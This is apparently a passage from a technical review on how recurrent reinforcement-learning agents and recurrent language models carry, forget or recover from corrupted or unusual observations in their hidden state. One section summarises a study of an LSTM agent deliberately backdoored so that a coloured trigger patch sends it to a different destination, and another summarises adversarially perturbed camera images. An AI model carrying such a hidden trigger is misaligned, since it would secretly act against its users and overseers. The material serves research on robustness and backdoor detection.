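The guarantees hold on average, over the observations that the true situation tends to produce. Kara and Yüksel chose an average because convergence can fail on very unlikely sequences of observations, and a strange observation is unlikely by definition. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, a sensor is wrong 1% of the time, and two agents give the true situation probabilities of 99.99% and 50%. One wrong reading lowers these to 99% and 1%, so the gap grows from 50 to 98 percentage points. Two correct readings then raise the second agent's probability to 99%. An unlikely observation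 can therefore briefly widen the gap between two agents' beliefs without preventing recovery.

The original test also assumes that the agent knows T and O. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) allows for errors in the agent's model and uses a stricter condition that replaces α with (1 − δ(T))(4 − 3δ(O)). The door that changes 30% of the time passes the original test at 0.64 but fails this one at 1.12. The stricter condition is also sufficient but not necessary, but the difference between the two matters because a trained network never has an exact model.

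### When even the exact belief stays wrong

In the T-Maze, only the first observation shows where the treasure lies, so each later square multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the belief unchanged. If the camera misreads that first sign 20% of the time, an agent with a perfect memory and a perfect model will take the wrong turn in 20% of episodes. No agent can do better, because the corridor contains nothing to correct the mistake. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) makes the same point about windows, noting that without forgetting, important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past, and a guarantee for any fixed window seems hopeless.

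As the table showed, a fact that never changes is less of a problem when evidence about it keeps arriving, but the evidence has to arrive in time. If a robot sees an image that favours the wrong pad by a million to one, and gets only five more readings before it must put the block down, it will choose the wrong pad.

A strange image halfway down the corridor has no bearing on where the treasure is, so an agent with a correct model would ignore it. But suppose the agent's model gives the image a probability of one in a billion if the treasure is up and one in a million if it is down. Both probabilities are tiny, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so the image counts as thousand-to-one evidence for "down". The agent's belief in "up" drops from 99% to 9% and stays there until the junction.

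The arithmetic in this example is correct, but the model is wrong because it doesn't allow for a broken camera. If the model includes a fault that produces such an image with probability one in ten thousand, whichever way the treasure lies, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 1.01 and the belief stays at 99%. Training that never includes faults does little to teach a network to allow for them, so its response to a strange image depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

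In the extreme case, an observation wrongly brings the belief in the left pad to exactly zero. Every later update then multiplies zero by something, so no number of correct readings can restore the belief. Kara and Yüksel note that their own result has this limit, since later data cannot repair a starting belief that rules out something true. The door example avoided this problem only because its model allowed for change at every step. If the model gives an observation zero probability in every situation, the rescaling in Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and yields no belief. The designer then has to decide how the agent should respond, for example by skipping the observation.

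### What guaranteed forgetting costs

A designer who can't supply a correct model of every possible fault might prefer a network that is certain to forget. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, worked out what such a network can do. They call a recurrent network stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that, for every input x and every pair of states h and h′,

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

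This is contraction at a fixed minimum rate. They compare the full network with a truncated copy that starts from zeros k steps ago and receives only the inputs since then. The truncated copy is therefore a feed-forward network. If B is the largest possible input and L is the most that the state can move per unit of input, the two hidden states differ by at most ε whenever

k ≥ log(LB / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

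Contraction keeps the full network's state within LB/(1 − λ) of zero, so the two states differ by at most that much when the truncated copy starts at zero. Each shared input then multiplies the difference by at most λ. With LB = 1, a window of 66 steps is enough to bring the difference within ε = 0.01 when λ = 0.9, compared with 917 steps when λ = 0.99 and 11,508 when λ = 0.999. If the output changes smoothly with the state, the two networks also make nearly the same predictions.

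Miller and Hardt extend the result to training. With further smoothness conditions and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the full and truncated networks make nearly the same predictions after training, and the truncation window only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

So a stable network, like a window agent, recovers from a strange image because old inputs stop affecting its output. Old facts fade for the same reason, as the cue did in the linear recurrence. In the T-Maze, contraction brings the states that follow "up" and "down" closer together, just as it would bring a contaminated state closer to a healthy one. A very sensitive output layer could still detect the small difference between the two cues, but it would also amplify whatever remained of a glitch.

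*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) restates this limit as a requirement that a stable network contract more slowly to forecast accurately when the distant past still matters. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) describes a related conflict in networks of damped oscillators, where damping weak enough to preserve memory beyond a certain length is too weak for stable training.

How much this hurts performance depends on the task. When Miller and Hardt forced LSTMs to be stable, the networks predicted notes in Bach chorales as well as before. At predicting words, their perplexity, a measure of error, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Part of that increase may come from the particular restrictions, which were stricter than stability requires. The unrestricted word and character models also contracted over 80 to 100 steps when Miller and Hardt measured them on inputs from the data. Stability in the strict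 sense has to hold for every input, so that measurement doesn't show that the models would contract on an unfamiliar one.

Long memory conflicts with *guaranteed* forgetting. A network can keep a cue and discard a glitch if it responds differently to the two, as a latch does when the glitch is too weak to flip it. But there is no guarantee that the network will tell them apart when the glitch is a new kind of input. Networks built to be stable avoid relying on this distinction by giving up some memory.

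A lasting change of behaviour after a novel observation can also be correct. Suppose a robot has seen a block on the left pad, and a person then swaps the two pads, which never happened in training. The robot should return the block to the right-hand position for the rest of the episode, and if it "recovered" its old belief, it would put the block in the wrong place. Its belief should therefore be compared with the one the image justified, rather than with that of an undisturbed copy that never saw the swap.

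## What happens when a trained recurrent agent receives a bad observation?

In theory, a bad observation can cause lasting damage or the agent can recover, so researchers have to disturb trained agents and measure what changes to find out which occurs. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test as part of a comparison of seven memory designs, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They first measured how much their agents relied on old observations that no longer mattered. Then they corrupted a single old observation and checked whether later decisions changed.

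### Two versions of every game

Wang and colleagues built POPGym Arcade, a collection of ten small video games, each in two versions. The current picture contains everything the agent needs in the fully observable version, but leaves some of it out in the partially observable version. Both versions have the same rules, rewards, picture format and five possible actions.

In CartPole, for example, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The full version shows the cart and the pole, with arrows for their velocities. The partial version shows the cart and pole in the first frame and only the arrows after that, so the agent must work out the current position from the starting position and all the velocities since. In Navigator, the agent must reach a treasure without touching explosives, and the partial version shows the locations of both only in the first frame.

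The fully observable version of each game serves as a control. The current frame contains all the information the agent needs, so any dependence on old frames is unnecessary. The scores confirm that the partially observable versions do require memory. On the hardest level of CartPole, where the maximum score is 1, a network without memory averaged 0.95 in the full version and 0.31 in the partial one. An agent with a linear recurrent unit (LRU) averaged 0.97 in the full version and 0.95 in the partial one.

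Memory can also get in the way. On the easiest level of fully observable Tetris, the network without memory averaged −0.23, while all seven memory designs scored about −0.99, close to the minimum of −1. The designs differ in how an old observation loses its influence:

| Memory design | How an old observation loses influence |
|---|---|
| GRU | A gate that depends on the old state and the new input mixes in new content |
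| MinGRU | A gate that depends only on the new input mixes in new content |
| LRU | Fixed factors shrink it at every step |
| Linear transformer | Later observations dilute it, but nothing removes it |
| Gated delta network | A later observation with similar features replaces it |
| Test-time training | Later learning steps overwrite it |
| Transformer | It stays in the cache until it leaves the window |

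Wang and colleagues trained each design on both versions of every game at three levels of difficulty, with five random seeds each. Their main training method was PQN, a simple form of Q-learning that does not store past experience.

### Old frames that still affect the value

To find out which observations a decision depends on, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the action values would change if any pixel of any earlier frame changed slightly. For a decision at step n, the total sensitivity to the frame at step t is

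zₜ = Σₐ ‖∂Qₙ(a) / ∂oₜ‖₁

where the sum runs over the actions a, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values for all pixels. Dividing by the total for all frames gives the share of each one:

ρₜ = zₜ / (z₀ + z₁ + … + zₙ)

If an episode has three frames with sensitivities of 1, 1 and 2, their shares of the total are 25%, 25% and 50%. The *recall density* is the average of these shares over many episodes, with time rescaled so that episodes of different lengths line up.

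Wang and colleagues found that, in fully observable games, the agents' recall density extended over the whole episode, even in a task as simple as CartPole. They call this *value smearing*. An agent that had learned to ignore irrelevant history would have put all of its recall density on the current frame. Smearing occurred with every memory design they used, although the agents could have avoided it because their networks included a connection that let the current frame bypass the memory.

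To check whether the smearing came from having to predict distant rewards, the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward. An LRU agent in fully observable CartPole still relied on old frames. Smearing also appeared with two other training methods, DQN and PPO. DQN learns action values from a store of past experience. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and old frames affected those probabilities.

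The study's project page, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, interprets the smearing as agents memorising noise. A milder possible explanation is that training does little to favour an estimate that uses only the latest frame over one that draws a little on each of the last twenty, or the reverse. Successive frames of a game are nearly alike, so the two estimates can be almost equally accurate.

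The difference would show only when a frame stops resembling its neighbours. Suppose the estimated value is the average of twenty contributions, one per frame, each about 0.9. If one of the earlier frames is corrupt and contributes −50, the estimate drops from 0.9 to about −1.6, even though the current frame is clear. This would explain why smearing and sensitivity to a single strange frame occur together, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

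As a measure of risk, recall density can overstate the influence of old frames or miss it. It measures each frame's share of a total, so an old frame can have a large share even when the total is too small to affect any decision. It also measures only the effect of slight changes. A latch that stores a cue barely responds to slight changes in the cue, so the cue would have almost no recall density even though it decides the action. A direct test therefore has to change an old frame substantially.

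### One noisy frame and a shuffled opening

In the first such test, Wang and colleagues recorded a trained agent playing an episode. They then added random noise to one frame and ran the network over the recording again, leaving the other frames and the recorded actions unchanged. Any later difference in the action values had to come from the noisy frame.

The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 1 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1 in these games. Unless the noisy values are clipped, more than 60% of them fall outside the range that an image can have, so the test resembles a camera failure more than an encounter with an unfamiliar object.

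In examples from CartPole with an LRU agent, the noise changed which action had the highest value 50 and 100 steps later. A 2025 preprint of the study, *POPGym Arcade*, contained a weaker example at 100 steps, where the noise made the action values negative but did not change the choice of action. The noise therefore seems to change the decision after 100 steps in some cases but not in others.

The effect occurred with more than one training method and memory design. Noise in one frame also changed the later action probabilities of PPO agents with an LRU or a GRU, and the relative action values of a DQN agent with a linear transformer.

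For the second test, the researchers shuffled the opening observations of a recorded episode, so every frame was familiar and only the order was new. This is the other kind of out-of-distribution observation. Wang and colleagues conclude from the two tests that such observations can contaminate memory and alter the policy far into the future.

Whether a lasting influence is a mistake depends on the version of the game. In fully observable CartPole, the next clean frame shows the cart and the pole, so a corrupt frame from 50 steps earlier should have no effect. In the partial version, if an agent tracks the cart by adding up velocities and misreads one, its estimate of the cart's position stays off by the same amount, because no later frame shows the position. An agent with a perfect memory and a correct model of camera faults would do better by ignoring the noisy frame and estimating the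 missing velocity from the neighbouring frames.

### Why this falls short of permanent damage

The tests use recordings, so when the network selects a different action at step 50, the next frame still shows the result of the original action. The tests therefore isolate the influence of the hidden state, but they can't show whether the pole would have fallen. Wang and colleagues do not report how much return a contaminated agent loses in closed loop.

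A changed choice may also reduce the return very little. If moving left has a value of 0.901 and moving right 0.900, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, but the agent loses only 0.001 of return. When the pole is nearly upright, the best two actions may often be this close. In the 2025 example, by contrast, the values changed greatly but the decision stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues present the contamination results as example plots, which show that the effect can occur but not what proportion of episodes or decisions it affects. In the 2025 preprint, they described the experiment as "just a proof of concept, not a rigorous analysis". The 2026 version adds more examples and training methods but still doesn't report that proportion.

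In this kind of test, the influence can't be permanent for a standard LRU, because the design keeps the size of every retention factor below 1. Two copies that receive the same later inputs must therefore converge eventually. This can take a long time, as in the earlier linear example, since a factor of 0.999 still leaves 90% of a difference after 100 steps. We would therefore expect a large disturbance to still have an effect at step 100 in a network with factors close to 1, but that effect may be gone by step 1,000 or 10,000.

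The linear transformer behaves differently because its state is a running sum. A strange frame's contribution stays in that sum until a reset. Its effect on decisions declines only because the model computes its output by dividing by a second sum, which keeps growing. Suppose the frame has 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. After 100 more ordinary frames, it still makes up 50/150, or a third, of the total. After 1,000 it makes up about 5%, and after 10,000 about 0.5%.

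These tests show that one bad observation can influence a trained agent for a long time, but not that the influence is permanent or reduces the agent's return.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured closed-loop performance with more than one corrupt frame. It tested four agents of the Dreamer type, which learn a recurrent model of their environment, on 20 simulated robot and control tasks. It made small changes to the camera images, designed to do as much harm as possible, during whole episodes, half of an episode or scattered frames. Early and frequent disturbances did the most damage. Early ones could also affect decisions after they had stopped, although clean frames partly corrected the hidden state.

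This is closer to a real failure than a recorded episode is, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden state, because the disturbance may also persist in the robot's surroundings. *ARB4WM* also provides little evidence about ordinary faults, such as a dirty lens, because it searches for the most harmful images.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes how such a failure can sustain itself. The study followed a maze agent and a running agent, both with learned world models, step by step through single test episodes. When an agent reached an unfamiliar situation, its hidden state became inaccurate and its policy chose poor actions. Those actions led to more unfamiliar situations, and this continued until the episode ended or the agent happened to return to a familiar one.

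The same study found that sometimes the model's predictions were poor but the hidden state still resembled those the policy was trained on, apparently because the model had mapped a new situation to the wrong familiar one. This error is harder to detect, because a monitor that checks only for unusual hidden states would miss it. In both cases the agent kept encountering unfamiliar scenes, so the result is more about the agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings than about its memory of one frame.

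### Agents that return to a stable cycle

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published results that suggest recurrent agents can recover. Their agents kept their hidden state while replaying the same maze or video-game level. The mazes were 10-by-10 grids with random obstacles, and the agent saw only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. The video games came from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba networks with either PPO or evolution strategies, which randomly change the weights and favour changes that improve the score.

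After a few episodes on the same level, a trained agent usually settled on a route and repeated it. Its hidden state then went through the same sequence in each episode and returned to within about 10⁻⁵ of its starting point. Li and colleagues describe this as a *limit cycle*, meaning a repeating loop of states that attracts nearby states.

To measure that attraction, they ran pairs of episodes that differed by a tiny disturbance and recorded the distance dₖ between the two after k steps. Their indicator is the average growth rate over K = 1,000 steps:

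Λ_K = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ ln(dₖ₊₁ / dₖ)

with the sum running from k = 0 to K − 1. The intermediate distances cancel, so the sum equals ln(d_K / d₀), and the indicator depends only on the first and last distances. A value of −0.01 means that about 0.005% of the disturbance is left after 1,000 steps. A value of −0.001 also counts as convergence, but it leaves 37%.

The values for trained agents clustered below zero in all three combinations the researchers plotted: a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and Mamba in the Procgen game Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values under the same procedure. The trained networks had therefore acquired their ability to recover through training, at least for tiny disturbances to agents that had already settled.

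In a further test, Li and colleagues added noise directly to the hidden state:

h̃ = h + εδ

Each entry of δ is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε sets the size of the disturbance. In most mazes and games, the hidden state left its cycle briefly and then returned. Recovery was slower in Bossfight and Bigfish, the two games where earlier sections noted long excursions.

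Li and colleagues give no value for ε, which makes their result hard to compare with the noisy frame. In a GRU with 256 entries, δ has a length of about 16, which is also the maximum length of a state whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. An ε of 1 would therefore overwhelm the state, while an ε of 0.01 would barely change it. They also added the noise directly to the hidden state, whereas a strange image reaches it through the network's input layers and gates. Such an image may push the state in a particular direction much more strongly than random noise would.

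The study also tested much larger differences, with less reassuring results. The researchers started a GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed each copy the same recorded observations from a successful episode for 1,000 steps. Many copies settled into stable cycles, but most of those cycles produced the wrong actions. This network could therefore stay in a wrong state indefinitely, even with perfect observations.

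Li and colleagues argue that these wrong cycles could not persist in a live episode, because wrong actions would lead to different observations and break the cycle. That is plausible, but the agent could leave a wrong cycle without returning to the right one.

A separate experiment in the mazes comes closer to answering this. An agent that starts in a new maze with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. With a hidden state copied from an agent that had already settled, it needed about 50. The researchers identified the combinations of hidden-state entries that corresponded most closely to the agent's route. Randomising only those combinations raised the figure to about 250 again, while randomising everything else left it at about 50.

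The direction of a disturbance can matter more than its size. Noise in most directions of the hidden state did no visible harm, but noise in a few erased the agent's memory of the maze. Even then, it did about as well as an agent new to the maze. It could explore and find the route again, so the damage was temporary and set it back roughly 200 steps.

The pseudocode for maze training resets the hidden state to zeros when an episode runs out of time, although in the accompanying description the state continues. If the later tests used the same rule as the pseudocode, some of the recovery may have come from these resets.

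### Brief, absent and lasting responses

*Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports how individual units of an LSTM respond to one strange observation. The researchers compared a normal agent with one deliberately altered to misbehave. Both had to cross a grid to a destination without falling into holes, and could see only the squares next to them. Each agent made 350 trips across a 27-by-27 grid, with about 90 to 100 holes in new places every time. At step 12, an unusual coloured patch appeared in the agent's view for one step.

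Yang and colleagues sorted the units' responses into three types. Some units reacted strongly and soon returned to their normal range, some hardly reacted, and some left their normal range for a long time. The normal agent showed only the first two types, and it could still find its way to its destination after the patch. Only the altered agent had lasting responses.

In the altered agent, the units with lasting responses appeared to hold the long-term goal. When the researchers changed these units by hand, the agent headed for a different destination but still avoided the holes. As in the mazes, a small part of the hidden state controlled the outcome, and a disturbance elsewhere would have mattered much less.

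The normal agent's recovery is encouraging because the patch was new to it and the test ran in closed loop. However, its destination was always in the same corner, so it had little need to remember anything for the whole trip. An agent with no long-lasting memory has nothing for a strange observation to overwrite. Yang and colleagues expected unaltered agents to need lasting responses in some layouts too, for example to complete a long U-turn after a dead end.

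The test also involved only one normal agent and one kind of patch, which covered only part of the view. The published curves are averages over the 350 trips, which can hide a few trips in which the response lasted. Lasting contamination may be uncommon in such agents, but 350 trips by one network can't rule it out for others.

### How all three results can hold

The Lyapunov indicator tests a very small disturbance, and the noisy frame tests a very large one. The indicator tracks a difference so small that it may not change a single action. In a maze with four possible moves, two copies of the agent that choose the same moves also see the same squares, so the indicator then measures only whether the difference between their hidden states fades. The noisy frame is a larger disturbance than any a working camera could produce. A network can recover from the small disturbance and still fail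 on the large one, just as a latch keeps its state under small inputs but switches when an input exceeds its threshold. In Li and colleagues' agents, small disturbances faded, but many random hidden states led to stable cycles with the wrong actions.

The effect of a bad observation also depends on when it occurs. Li and colleagues measured recovery after the agent had found its route. Before then, the hidden state holds partial information about where the agent has been and has no established cycle to return to. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that early disturbances are especially harmful, although an early disturbance also leaves more of the episode in which to lose reward. Timing alone does not determine the outcome, however. In the LSTM study, the normal agent coped with a patch that appeared at step 12 of a trip of at least 26 steps.

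Repetition may explain the most, because an agent that replays the same level sees the same squares in each episode, and every pass gives it another chance to correct its hidden state. Li and colleagues prove a version of this. If each update multiplies the difference between two hidden states by at most λ < 1, and the inputs repeat every T steps, then one pass multiplies the difference by at most λᵀ, and the state converges to a single cycle. With λ = 0.99 and T = 50, at most 61% of a difference is left after one episode and 0.7% after ten.

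The proof assumes that the state stays in a region where every update shrinks differences between states. The researchers checked this for a GRU that had settled into a cycle in a maze. They computed the local Jacobians at 50 points along the cycle and found no direction in which differences grew. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because they ignored the inputs and used a simplified equation for the network.

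The researchers studied Bossfight and Bigfish with the same methods, so the two games can be compared. In both, enemies or fish move in ways the agent doesn't fully control, so the observations don't settle into a short repeating pattern. Recovery was slower in these games, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of repetition. They limit their conclusions to tasks that consist of repeated episodes.

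Recovery is even harder when a task shows its cue only once, as in the T-Maze. If a strange image erases the cue from the agent's memory, no later observation restores it, and exploring may be impossible or too late. None of the three studies tested this case in closed loop with an unaltered agent, so they don't show how often one bad observation makes such an agent fail the task.

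## Can training or design make the hidden state recover?

Li and colleagues' agents recovered from small disturbances, but many random hidden states led the same kind of network into stable cycles of wrong actions. Both results could arise because training adjusts the weights to work well from the hidden states that occur during training, and a strange observation may produce a state that never occurred. A designer can train the network from a wider range of hidden states, or choose an update rule that limits how much any input can change the hidden state.

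### What ordinary training leaves open

Each training episode usually starts from a hidden state of zeros, which ordinary observations then update. Suppose one entry of the state always stays between −0.2 and 0.2 during training. One network might pull any value of this entry back towards 0. Another might pull values back towards 0 only within that range and have a second resting point at 0.9. Both get the same return in training, so training doesn't favour the first. If a strange image then pushes the entry to 0.8, the first network recovers and the second settles at 0.9.

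Short training sequences narrow the range further. Luo and colleagues note that recurrent agents often learn from segments of episodes, because full episodes make training unstable. The trained agent then runs for longer than any sequence it learned from. Designers can add pauses or noise during training, but this prepares the agent only for the faults they thought of.

### Practice with other starting states

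Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this gap in language models. A recurrent language model can in principle read a text of any length, but its predictions often become much worse beyond the length used in training. The text is much the same at position 100,000 as at position 100, so the change must come from the hidden state. Their *unexplored states hypothesis* is that such a model has overfitted to the states it reached in training, which are only some of those it would reach if it kept running.

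Several observations fit this explanation. Models trained on short sequences failed more readily, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid failure. Additional training on short sequences also made failure more likely. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters began to fail on long texts only after it had been trained on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. In another Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between position 2,048, where the training sequences ended, and position 8,192.

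To measure how far early tokens (words or parts of words) still influence the output, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared predictions made with and without them:

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σᵥ |q(v | x₀…x_T) − q(v | xₜ…x_T)|

Here q is the model's probability that the next token is v. This measure is called *effective remembrance*. It is 0 if removing everything before position t doesn't change the prediction, and 1 if the predictions with and without that text don't overlap at all. If the model gives "left" a probability of 90% with the full text and 60% with the shortened text, and "right" gets the rest both times, the measure is 0.3. At four times the training length, the failing models' predictions still depended heavily on the opening tokens, thousands of positions back. This resembles state contamination, although the opening tokens were ordinary.

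Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained finished Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, changing only the hidden state each sequence started from. They tested the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slight improvement | Failed | Failed |
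| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Failed |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence (*state passing*) | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | Worked | Worked | Worked |

The last method is *truncated backpropagation through time*. It carries the state from one part of a text to the next but stops the training signal at the boundary. Its results were very similar to those of state passing, so the models needed practice from realistic states but did not need to work through long texts. Noise may have failed in the largest model because the entries of a real state depend on one another, and independent random numbers don't reproduce those dependencies.

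After 500 steps of state passing, models trained on 2,048-token sequences handled texts of 128,000 tokens. The method also worked on three other recurrent designs. It stopped the distribution of state values from drifting beyond the training length, even though the values themselves were larger than before at almost every position. It also reduced the influence of distant tokens.

A model could pass such a test by forgetting everything more than 2,048 tokens old. To rule this out, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu hid a five-digit number in filler text. After fine-tuning with matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved it perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. The gains were smaller in a copying task, where models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy 300 tokens. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

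All of this concerns language models reading long texts, so its relevance to agents is an inference. State passing may help agents because the old state describes an unrelated text. A model that relies on that state predicts badly, so training rewards ignoring misleading content, which a contaminated agent also needs to do. But those states all come from ordinary text. A corrupted image may produce a state that no ordinary history reaches, and state passing would not expose the agent to that state during training.

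The method also suits some tasks better than others. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not use it for the hidden-number task, because each final state in that task comes just after the number has appeared, so it may be a poor starting point. The same could be true of a robot's state just after it has put the block back.

### Too little forgetting

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the same failure differently, arguing that the models never learned to forget. Its Mamba-2 models were trained on about 8,000 tokens and found a hidden number almost perfectly within that length. Most failed beyond 16,000 tokens, even when the number was among the most recent tokens. If the models had only lost old content, they would still have found a recent number, so the old content must have been interfering with the new. The paper's original title called this failure *state collapse*.

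Mamba-2 has a built-in way to forget, because it multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step. But some parts of the trained network still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. The state was large enough to hold a whole training sequence, so training had not penalized the model for keeping everything. In a model trained from scratch on 512 tokens at a time, retrieval from longer texts worsened as training went on and the network gradually shifted from forgetting to retaining.

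When Chen and colleagues made finished models forget more, without any further training, performance on long texts improved. One method multiplied the retention factors by 0.9999 and weakened new content by a quarter. The first change alone would leave 45% of a fully retained item after 8,000 steps. This method made predictions on short texts worse. Another method removed old content exactly:

h̃ₜ = hₜ − (αₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ × … × αₜ) hₜ₋ᵣ

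The α's are the retention factors, and the result contains only contributions from the last r inputs. In an agent, a strange frame would drop out of a layer's state after r steps, and so would any cue of the same age. With several layers, some influence can last longer, because each layer passes the contents of its window to the next.

Networks can also learn to forget if the training sequences are long enough. Chen and colleagues found that the length required rises in proportion to the size of the state, so an agent with a larger hidden state may learn to forget less. Learned forgetting can be selective. After further training on longer sequences, a 370-million-parameter model found the hidden number almost perfectly in 256,000 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu obtained a similar result in a larger model by fine-tuning it on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, with matched noise as the starting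 state. This suggests that long training sequences are not the only way to prepare a model for long texts.

### Agents that run for longer than they trained

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by training several kinds of agent on tasks of at most 500 steps and then running them with fixed weights for 4,000 steps. In one task, Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. A GRU agent reached 29.6 doors in a 500-step task. When the room stayed the same for 4,000 steps, it reached 40.6 in the last 500, so its hidden state did not collapse. This does not contradict the findings on Mamba, because the GRU's state was only about 3 kilobytes and the agent kept encountering the same facts.

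When the key and door moved every 500 steps and nothing cleared the memory, the GRU agent reached only 1.6 doors per new layout. With a fresh hidden state, it would probably have reached nearly 30 in the same 500 steps. The most likely cause is that its hidden state was full of information about the old layout. The length of the run can't explain the drop, because the agent performed well for 4,000 steps in an unchanged room.

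This is probably the clearest closed-loop evidence that a recurrent agent can fail to recover. Each observation was of a familiar kind, but the key and door had never moved partway through a task during training. The misleading memory had built up over hundreds of observations, so the result does not show that one bad frame would do as much damage. The drop was also much smaller in a task where the maze changed every 1,000 steps but the controls stayed the same. The GRU agent reached 16.1 goals per 500 steps on the fourth maze, compared with 19.1 at the end of a run in a single maze.

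A network can run for a long time without error and still be unable to recover from one. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) describes networks that learned to track the last digit of a running sum (the sum modulo 10). They trained on sequences of 5 to 20 digits, and six of ten training runs produced a network that made no mistakes at 100,000 times that length. Yet if such a network misreads a 3 as a 4, every later answer is too high by 1, modulo 10, because the task requires it to carry the running sum forward, including any error in it.

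### Small changes to the weights

Training disturbs the hidden state in another way, because every learning step changes the update rule f. A tiny change in f slightly alters the first hidden state, which feeds into the next update, and the differences build up. Luo and colleagues measured this in a simulated walking robot that could observe its velocities but not its positions. They compared the network's actions before and after one learning step. At the first step of the episode, changing the recurrent part affected the actions about as much as changing the ordinary layers. By step 20, the effect of the recurrent change had grown by 400%, and it levelled off after about 250 steps at roughly ten times its initial size.

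The researchers had to raise the ordinary layers' *learning rate*, the size of each training step, twentyfold to produce changes of that size through those layers alone. Their remedy, RESeL, gives the recurrent part a much smaller learning rate than the rest, typically 0.00001 instead of 0.0003. The ordinary layers can then learn quickly while the hidden states they receive stay fairly consistent. When both parts used 0.0003, performance dropped sharply, and some runs failed with infinite or undefined outputs. The separate rate also helped agents that used a GRU instead of Mamba.

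RESeL makes training steadier, but it does not train an agent to recover from a strange image. The levelling-off of differences between two copies of the network doesn't prove that old differences fade, because in any bounded network they must stop growing at some point, even if the network is chaotic.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that learn from recorded data. It recommends a learning rate 3 to 300 times smaller for the recurrent part, tuned separately for each dataset, because it argues that hidden states can diverge exponentially as the history grows. This is a stronger claim than Luo and colleagues' bound, in which the growth levels off. The smaller rate also slowed learning in a way that reduced overestimated action values, so steadier hidden states may not explain all of the benefit.

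### Gates and decay

The original LSTM had no way to remove old content. Its memory vector only accumulated:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

Here gₜ is the new content and iₜ is the gate that admits it. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins found that on continuous streams, with no marked endings at which to reset the network, the memory values could grow without limit. If an entry gains 0.1 per step, it reaches 100 after 1,000 steps. The network reads it through a tanh function, which gives almost exactly 1 for 100 and for 99, so new content no longer registers. Their solution was the forget gate fₜ:

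cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

With a gate of 0.9, the same entry never exceeds 1. A gate near 0 clears the entry, so the network can learn to reset parts of its memory. An upper limit below 1 on the gate keeps the memory bounded but doesn't guarantee that the gate closes at the right moment. Chen and colleagues' models had such a mechanism and barely used it. In Yarden and colleagues' Mamba models, the gates often responded too late.

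Another approach is to tie forgetting to measured time. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, use the update

hₜ = k ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − k) ⊙ ĥₜ, with k = exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the number of seconds since the last observation, τ is a time constant for each entry, and ĥₜ is a candidate between −1 and 1. The state always stays between −1 and 1. If τ is 10 seconds, an entry keeps 90% of its old value over one second and 37% over ten, and if observations arrive every 0.1 seconds, one frame can move it by at most 0.02. However, the network computes τ from the current image and the old memory, so a strange image could make τ very short. The candidate also depends on the old memory and can restore what the decay removes, as in a GRU.

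Liang and colleagues trained robot policies on observations 0.1 seconds apart and then halved the observation rate. In one simulated task, the robot sees a brief signal and must cross a passage 6 to 9 seconds later. A GRU policy's success rate fell from 92% to 4%. Giving the GRU the measured interval as an extra input hardly helped, as its success rate still fell from 90% to 5%. The success rate of the policy with time-based decay fell only from 97.3% to 96.7%, and that policy was just as successful when observations went missing.

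Only the timing of the images was new. In training, the GRU's extra input had always been 0.1, so the network had never been trained to respond to 0.2. The decay formula, however, gives a response for any interval. This is a good argument for building a rule into the design, although only for the kind of change that the rule describes. The policy also depends on an accurate clock. When Liang and colleagues supplied half or double the true interval, success on this task dropped to zero.

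### Replacing and correcting

Decay weakens all the content of an entry alike. A more targeted design rewrites what the memory holds. Wang, Xue and colleagues' own agent has a transformer that reads up to 32 recent steps together with a short summary of everything earlier. Once those 32 steps are full, the network computes a new summary from the old one and the recent steps. They compared two ways to store it:

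Zₙ₊₁ = P(Wₙ) or Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + P(Wₙ)

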